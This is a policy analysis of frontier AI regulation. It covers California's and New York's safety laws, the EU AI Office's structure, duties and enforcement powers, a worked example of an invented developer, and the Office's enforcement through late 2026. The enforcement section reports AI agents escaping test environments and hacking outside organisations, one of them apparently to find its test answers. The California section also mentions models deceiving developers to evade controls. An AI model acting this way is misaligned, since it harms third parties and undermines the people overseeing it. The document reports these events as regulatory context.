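Developers' lasting duties, with deadlines and penalties, come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

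Under the act, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Reportable incidents include loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters, if either causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

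The larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The act treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California therefore receives some information about models that the public cannot yet use, which the federal government now gets only from developers that volunteer it. The state does not receive notice of training runs. Its attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

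New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

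The RAISE Act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers, to oversee large developers and publish an annual report. The department already requires the firms it supervises to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience running this kind of system. California added AI incidents to the work of an emergency agency, whereas New York will have officials assigned specifically to follow frontier developers. The office is probably the closest thing to a dedicated AI regulator that any American law has created, though the attorney general holds the power to sue for penalties.

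Illinois's frontier law requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, while the White House accord leaves them voluntary. In the autumn of 2026, California signed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. This addresses a weakness in both approaches, since an audit is worth little if the company can hire anyone it likes.

From January 2027, a developer with a serious incident will have up to 15 days to notify California but only 72 hours to notify New York, and notifying the federal government will be voluntary. Companies complain about such differences, and some in Washington want to remove them through pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 that would have temporarily set aside certain state AI laws. The firm also reported that the Justice Department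 had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. By early December, neither the draft nor the lawsuit had displaced the frontier AI laws of California or New York.

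## How the European AI Office was set up

The European AI Office began work in 2024 as part of the European Commission's civil service, although the European Parliament had twice asked for a body more separate from the Commission.

### From a proposed agency to an office

In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament first asked the Commission, which drafts nearly all EU legislation, to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. Members had driverless cars, drones and care robots in mind. The agency would have given public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which never proposed the agency.

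The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a European Artificial Intelligence Board rather than an AI Office. National supervisors would sit on the board and the Commission would chair it. The board would give advice and help countries apply the law consistently, but the countries would enforce it. This suited a draft that dealt with uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

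OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that gap hard to ignore. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for an "AI Office" that would be an independent EU body with legal personality, so it could sign contracts, hold property and go to court in its own name. The Parliament then had to negotiate with the member states' governments. Under the deal they reached on 8 December 2023, the Commission would supervise general-purpose models, and the new body would keep the name "AI Office" but would not be independent.

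The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, before the Parliament had held its final vote on the AI Act. The Commission said preparations for the new law should start as soon as possible. According to Bonini (2024), the launch plan provided for five units and 140 employees, at work from 16 June. The Act came into force on 1 August. Under the Act, any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so in law the Office's decisions are the Commission's.

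### What follows from being an office

An EU agency needs a founding law passed by both the Parliament and the national governments, while the Commission can rearrange its own departments by a simple decision. The *Meroni* ruling of 1958 was also a legal obstacle to an agency, because it limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to outside bodies. The EU's Court of Justice has since relaxed those limits somewhat, but taking a frontier model off the market involves a great deal of discretion, so it was safer to leave that power with the Commission.

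The 2024 decision puts the Office inside the Commission's department for digital policy and makes it follow that department's annual plan. The Office's head answers to the department's director-general and, above that, to the commissioner for technological sovereignty, currently Henna Virkkunen. An EU agency would normally have its own director and a management board with seats for the member states.

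The Office risks having politicians hold back a case for reasons unrelated to AI. The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) notes that recent European antitrust fines on American technology companies have irked President Trump. A company can ask the Court to overturn a decision against it, but challenging the Commission's failure to open a case is much harder.

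The Office has no budget of its own either. Under the 2024 decision, its permanent officials had to come from the department's existing staff. The money for contract staff and operations comes from the Digital Europe Programme, a fund that mainly pays for the development and spread of digital technology. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites an estimate of €46.5 million for the Office, compared with £100 million in starting funds for Britain's testing institute, which has no law to enforce.

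### Units, staff and hiring

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and two advisers. The AI safety unit deals with the most capable models, and the regulation and compliance unit handles the rest of the AI Act. The other four units cover excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. One adviser is responsible for science and the other for international affairs.

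Published staff numbers for the Office differ. The Commission's page gives more than 125 employees. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes a reply from Virkkunen to a Polish member of the Parliament that puts the total above 140, with over 40 people in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. If that is right, the Office took about two years to reach the size announced at its launch. Journalists writing just before enforcement began reported slightly fewer people in the safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gave 37. AP wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office, but it may have been describing the existing safety unit, since the numbers are so close.

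Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people in total, about half of the Office's staff. About 40 more posts are expected in the two units during 2027, according to the article.

Hiring has been the Office's most persistent problem. Transformer found job advertisements offering lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Only EU citizens can apply, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Britain's institute will consider people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and can pay above normal civil service rates. By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical, and at least two people had left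 the AI Office to join it that year. The Office has also recruited well, hiring researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute for its safety unit.

The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole Office, ran it as well. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser when the Commission chose Delescluse to head the unit in December 2025. Delescluse is a long-serving official who worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but, according to tportal, no direct experience in AI safety.

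Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Both figures are guesses about a workload that barely existed at the time. Forty people are not obviously too few to supervise the dozen or so developers of the largest models. But it is unclear whether enough of the forty can judge a frontier developer's safety tests, and whether the Office can spare them now that it is also responsible for many finished products.

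### The bodies around the Office

The final Act kept the board proposed in 2021. This AI Board has a representative from each member state, coordinates the national authorities and advises on policy. The Office runs the Board's secretariat. An advisory forum of companies, start-ups, universities, think tanks and campaign groups contributes technical expertise.

The scientific panel of independent experts has more influence over individual cases. It can send the Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can then put the model in the category with the heaviest duties, and may also do so without an alert (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024, *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*). The Office may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model, which could make up for some of the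 expertise it has failed to hire.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are products that people use, such as chatbots or diagnostic tools. A model is the trained component inside a system, and the same model can run inside thousands of systems from different companies.

### A chatbot and a hiring tool

The current division of work comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It amends the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells a chatbot that runs on it, while an unrelated firm pays for access to the same model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants.

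The Office supervises the model in both cases. It also supervises the chatbot, because the same company made it and the model. It would check, for example, that the chatbot tells people they are talking to a machine. If the Danish authority suspects a breach by the developer, it cannot run its own case and must send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

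National authorities oversee the hiring tool. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so from 2 December 2027 the tool's maker will have to meet special requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. A national authority will check the maker and the employers that use the tool. If it found that the tool marked down women and suspected that the model was at fault, it would first ask for the information it needed. If it could not get that information, the Office could compel the developer to hand it over. The developer and the toolmaker must also have a written agreement on the information and technical access that the toolmaker needs to comply. The amendment added fines for breaking this duty.

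If the model's developer sells the hiring tool, directly or through a subsidiary, the Office would instead supervise the toolmaker, even if the tool were identical. National authorities would still supervise the employers that bought it. This arrangement makes more sense to the regulator than to an applicant, because one team can trace a fault from the product back to the model without asking another authority for the file.

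National authorities are still responsible for a developer's systems if these belong to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, or if they help run critical infrastructure or assist the courts. They are also responsible for certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

ChatGPT comes under the Office by another route as well. The amendment makes the Office responsible for every AI system in a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the Commission has put ChatGPT in the search engine category. Two Commission teams therefore work on the same product under two laws, and each needs the company's consent to use information the other has collected. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface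 has recommended that the teams connect their risk assessments, which the consent rule will make harder.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Before the amendment, the AI Act already let the Office supervise a system whose provider had also built the model, but it did not exclude national authorities and contained few rules on how the Office should proceed. The adopted text makes the Office's authority over these systems exclusive and extends it to companies in the same group and to the very large platforms. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

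Under the amendment, the Office can also order the companies behind these systems to provide information, to give access to a system and explain it, and to preserve data. Its inspectors can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether the investigation is needed.

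The text allows these inspections only at premises "located in the Union", and the largest developers do most of their work in the United States. The Office can still demand documents from them.

A company under investigation may offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. Before it decides that there has been a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. It can then order changes, impose a fine, and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty. The Office must publish its decisions, and it must warn the national authority concerned before it takes a system off that country's market. Fines go into the EU's general budget rather than to the Office, though the Office can recover the cost of its work from a company that broke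 the rules.

For some high-risk systems, chiefly biometric ones, the Act requires an outside assessment before sale. The Office is now responsible for these assessments when the system falls under its authority. Private testing bodies will carry them out on the Commission's behalf, at the provider's expense. These assessments are the closest the Office comes to licensing, and they have little to do with frontier models. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's authority must also report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

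Member states had resisted some of this during the negotiations. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft that restricted the Commission more than the previous one. The amendment did not change the Office's powers over the models themselves, which took effect on 2 August as originally scheduled.

The governments and the Parliament also wrote into the Act that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, without giving a number. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the Commission wanted 53 more people for its wider enforcement role and for a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out new systems.

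### Industrial aims and the case for a separate agency

From the start, the Commission also gave the Office the job of promoting AI. The 2024 decision directs it to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI that will "contribute to the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union". The Office's web page lists a plan to turn Europe into an "AI continent", a strategy for getting companies to adopt AI, and a programme for generative AI in 14 industrial sectors. Critics worry that officials who want European AI companies to succeed will be lenient with them, or with the American models that European companies build on.

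The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A *New York Times* investigation based on more than 20 interviews, as summarised in Uuk's newsletter, found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. But the Commission proposed the largest concession to industry so far, the postponement of the high-risk duties, and the Parliament and the governments voted for it. An independent regulator would also have had to apply the new dates.

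Before the Office existed, Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, drew up terms of reference for an EU agency after a focus group and consultations with experts. They compared their design with the board in the 2021 proposal. Their agency would be central to the law, protect human rights and what they call human flourishing, and help keep the legal definition of AI up to date. The Office has since filled part of the gap they saw by giving the EU a central body with technical staff and the power to investigate.

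Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, concludes that a stronger agency is still worthwhile now that the Office exists. Pavlidis expects it to improve risk assessment, make policy more consistent, ease international cooperation and serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty. The last reason fits poorly with the complaint about industrial aims, since the commissioner who already oversees the Office is responsible for sovereignty.

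The reply to both proposals is that a Commission office could start sooner and use powers the Commission already had. The Office legally existed four weeks after the Commission signed the decision, whereas a law to found an agency would probably have taken years. But the safety unit then went about a year and a half without a permanent head. The argument about speed also applied to 2024 and does not settle what the EU should do now. The Commission's own decision allows for a revision once the Act is in place.

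The point about powers has held up better. Christoph observes that central enforcement avoids a problem with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce unevenly, some of them with too few staff. The Commission could also copy its own recent enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Within months of the Act's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine within the first year, but Christoph argues that they persuaded platforms to take the law seriously. The team enforcing the Act had more staff than the AI Office, and years of experience with competition cases.

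A separate agency would not necessarily fix the Office's other weaknesses. EU agencies hire under much the same staff rules and pay scales as the Commission, so the salary gap with AI companies would remain. Novelli and colleagues note that most agencies keep strong ties to their "parent" department in the Commission, which would reduce the gain in independence. They prefer a hybrid, in which a Commission department works alongside one or more arm's-length agencies. The Commission could then keep the power to fine a developer or withdraw a model, which would avoid the legal limits on delegation, while an agency with its own budget tested the models and published its findings.

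## What the European AI Office requires of large models

The European AI Office supervises model developers under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets two tiers of duties. The lower tier applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The upper tier adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Both tiers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

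### Duties of every provider

A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, and give it to the Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

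Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much compute its training used. The Commission treats a company that adapts someone else's model as a provider only in exceptional cases, when the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute.

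A developer can't avoid the duties by keeping a model in-house and selling only its output. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

Providers have longer to make older models comply. The deadline for any model on the market before August 2025 is 2 August 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

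### Models with systemic risk

A model belongs in the upper tier if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total qualifies. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include the size of its training data, its test results and how many businesses in the EU use it.

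Article 55 sets out the extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from the model's development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

Article 55 is short and general, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 requires a provider that does not follow it to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Providers that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more certainty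 about what the Commission expects.

### A developer plans a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose Tarnfield, an invented company in Toronto with annual revenue of €2 billion, approves a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March 2027. It intends to sell the model in Europe and has signed the Code. The run would use about 1.4 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

Tarnfield must first notify the European Commission. Under *Article 52*, as published by the Commission, a provider has to do so without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model passes the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies have to reserve chips long before they use them, so Tarnfield knows on 1 March that its training run will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. Its notice is due by 15 March, before the model exists.

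The notice must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means including an estimate of training compute. Under the guidelines, the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so a company can't get below the threshold by counting only the main run. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%. Even if Tarnfield's figure were 30% too high, the run would come to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

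Tarnfield does not need permission and can start training on the day it sends the notice. The EU therefore requires notification for frontier models, not a licence.

#### Arguing that the model is not dangerous

With its notice, Tarnfield can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might point out that OpenAI released a model of roughly this size in 2023 and that the best models of 2027 are far more capable. That argument is reasonable, but Tarnfield would have no test results to support it because the model is still untrained. The company carries the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it must reject them, and the model stays in the upper tier. Article 52 does not suspend the duties while the Commission decides.

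When the Commission designates a model as subject to the stricter rules, which it can do even if the model is below the threshold, the company may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Novelli and colleagues expect companies to use this procedure actively and perhaps go to the EU's Court of Justice, as Amazon and Zalando did when the Commission classed them as very large platforms. Novelli and colleagues consider the right to object a necessary check on the Commission, but think rich companies could also use it to delay the stricter rules.

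If Tarnfield did not notify the Commission, the Commission could still learn of the model, designate it as having systemic risk, and fine the company for the missing notice. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, so customers can see which models are in the upper tier.

#### The risk framework

Under the Code, Tarnfield must finish a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of its notice and at least two weeks before release. If it sent the notice on 15 March, the framework is due by 12 April at the latest. Tarnfield must then give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

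The framework is a statement of how the company decides whether a model is safe enough. It defines tiers of risk, usually by what the model is able to do, and describes the safeguards that each tier calls for. It also names the people responsible and estimates when the company expects to reach the next tier. The Code requires every signatory to cover four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
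- loss of human control over the model
- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks that its own model might pose.

Companies set their own risk tiers. Tarnfield could decide that a model which guides a biology graduate through making a known pathogen needs stronger safeguards than one which only summarises textbooks. Another developer could set its tiers differently. The Code obliges a company to justify its choice, and to go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable, so the company that has paid for the training run is also the first to judge whether to stop.

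#### Evaluations, security and the model report

The framework also has to set the points during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which Tarnfield will run quick evaluations. Tarnfield must run the full set before release. Its testers have to try hard to bring out the model's abilities, for example by giving it tools or removing its refusals, because a determined user or someone who stole the model could do the same.

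The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A company may do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives companies an incentive not to search thoroughly.

Tarnfield must meanwhile protect the model's parameters from theft. The Code asks for security good enough to stop insiders, including employees, and outside groups that do not work for a state. This protection must continue until the company publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

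By the day of release, Tarnfield must give the Office a Safety and Security Model Report. It describes the model and how it is meant to behave, what the evaluations found, which safeguards are in place, and why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. If the report is late for good reason, the Office may accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days. The company must update the report when something undermines its reasoning, such as a new way to bypass the safeguards.

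#### When something goes wrong

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines in days, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
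| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Suppose an attacker copies Tarnfield's parameters in December 2027. The company finds out on the 6th and must send a first report by the 11th, even if it doesn't yet know who did it. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report no later than 60 days after that.

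New York's 72-hour deadline will be stricter than the Code's for most incidents, though the European list covers more kinds of harm.

### What the Office can see

The Office receives a notice before a training run, the framework soon afterwards and a report at release. Between those documents, it relies on information that it requests or that someone reports to it, because it has no equipment in developers' data centres and no live feed from them.

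The Office runs a whistleblower tool for employees and others who work with model providers. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A second channel lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, so an ordinary user who suspects that a model is unsafe has no formal channel to report it.

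Three European groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this weakness in an open letter to EU leaders. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including figures for compute use and evaluation results. Their concern about compute is especially reasonable, because a developer that wanted to hide a training run would start by understating its size. The technical means of checking exist, at least in part, and a later section describes them.

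### The Office's tools, from mild to severe

The Office can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

**Access to the model.** If the documents are not enough, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to the source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure, up to every level that the provider's own employees have. It may also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did, so Tarnfield could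 not work out which tests the Office had run and prepare its next model for them.

The rules for the experts are meant to keep them independent. Before appointing one, the Commission must look at any ownership, staff or funding shared with the provider, and at any contract with it during at least the previous 12 months. This will shrink an already small pool, since many people who can test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them.

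The power marks a change from a few months earlier, when the Commission could only wait for companies to offer access. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model. Anthropic had met officials four or five times without discussing access.

**Requests to comply or reduce risk.** The Office can ask a provider to comply with the Act. If its evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, it can also ask for safeguards against that risk. The Act describes both as "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. A provider may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

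The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. These measures work for a model that customers reach through the provider's servers, because the provider can shut off access, but they would do little about a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach has to be intentional or negligent. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, which include breaking the Act's rules, answering a request for information falsely or not at all, ignoring an order, and refusing access to the model.

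For Tarnfield the calculation is:

0.03 × €2,000,000,000 = €60,000,000

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €300 million it is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €9 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The Commission has to set the actual fine in proportion to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

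A €60 million fine would hurt Tarnfield, but it is probably less than the training run cost. The maximum for a company with tens of billions in revenue would be hundreds of millions or more, though such a company can also afford more. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until it complied could do more damage than a fine. That seems right for a frontier developer, whose newest model earns money for only a few months before a better one replaces it.

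#### The emergency route

In an urgent case, the Commission can impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows a breach.

This is the nearest European equivalent to the American letter that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Commission's version has a published legal basis and requires at least an apparent breach of the Act, so it would be harder to use against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

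Formal proceedings are slower. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, though its outside lawyers and experts can see more of them than its employees can.

### Who signed the Code

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act.

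Meta refused to sign the Code, but under the Act it must still evaluate and secure its largest models and report incidents, and it must persuade the Office that its own methods are adequate. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright. Both companies can still argue that a particular measure in the Code goes beyond what the law requires, an argument that signatories have in effect given up.

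### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

By early December 2026 the Commission had sent requests for information but had not fined any model provider or opened formal proceedings against one under the Act.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He writes that the Office had been very cooperative until August, and that the requests showed it now expected companies to have used that time to prepare. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong.

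More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions. Most of this first round seems to have dealt with the lower tier. Mondaq describes more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Separate requests to developers of some of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

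#### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

Two sets of incidents in the summer have become the first test of the Act's limits. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security, the agent was looking for the answers to its test. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated environments to the internet.

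Accounts differ on how the Commission found out. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both accounts could be true if the companies gave only short notice.

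Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control. In November it asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

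The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

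#### Does the Act cover testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying that a company that lets a model break out of a test may have failed to assess the model's risks properly.

The Commission has the stronger argument in at least some cases. Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify starts before there is a model to sell, so legislators can't have meant to leave development entirely outside the law. The case for the exemption is also weak if the model under test was already on sale, though it is much stronger if nobody outside the company had used the model. If the Court of Justice read the exemption broadly, the Office would have little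 power over the stage at which the 2026 accidents happened.

### Too heavy or too late

Companies and the Trump administration complain that the rules are a burden. Meta makes the most specific objection, that the Code adds duties beyond those in the Act, which it has to obey. The rules do create work for a company like Tarnfield, which needs a notice, a framework, a report for each major model, and a team that can meet a two-day deadline.

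Supporters of the rules reply that the heavy duties fall on very few companies, which already do much of the work. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, and California requires large ones to. A framework and some outside testers are cheap next to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The complaint about uncertainty remains, because nobody will know how strict the Office is until it has decided a case.

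Critics on the other side say that Europe acts too late. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, noted that the Hugging Face attack came days before the Commission could fine anyone, and said that Europe's response had been "silence". The year's delay before fines was deliberate. According to EUbusiness, the Office planned to spend the first year helping providers comply, particularly those that had signed the Code. Providers had legal duties during that year but faced no penalty for ignoring them.

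Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The six months end in early February 2027. Four months into enforcement, the Office has asked many questions quickly but has not yet publicly used its power to demand access to a model.

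Arguably, four months is short for a competition-style investigation, and a rushed decision that the Court later struck down would do more harm than a slow one. The timing within each model's life is harder to defend, because the Office receives Tarnfield's full safety case on the day of release, after the company has tested the model for months. The Office could in principle use its emergency powers to stop a dangerous model earlier, but it would first have to learn about the danger, most likely from Tarnfield.

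## National bodies in Spain, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom

Each EU country must name authorities to oversee the many AI products that the European AI Office does not supervise. It needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale and in use, and one notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that assess high-risk systems. These authorities must act independently, but EU law lets each country decide their form, so governments could create one new AI body or add AI to the work of existing regulators. Spain, Ireland and Poland each combined the two options differently. The United Kingdom, outside the EU, has debated the same choice without a deadline.

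### Spain: one agency among several authorities

Spain moved first, approving the statute of the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) by royal decree in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act came into force. AESIA is an autonomous agency attached to the ministry for digital transformation, with offices in A Coruña, in the north-west. It had about 30 staff in mid-2025, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority* (Króliński, 2026), a policy brief for the think tank interface.

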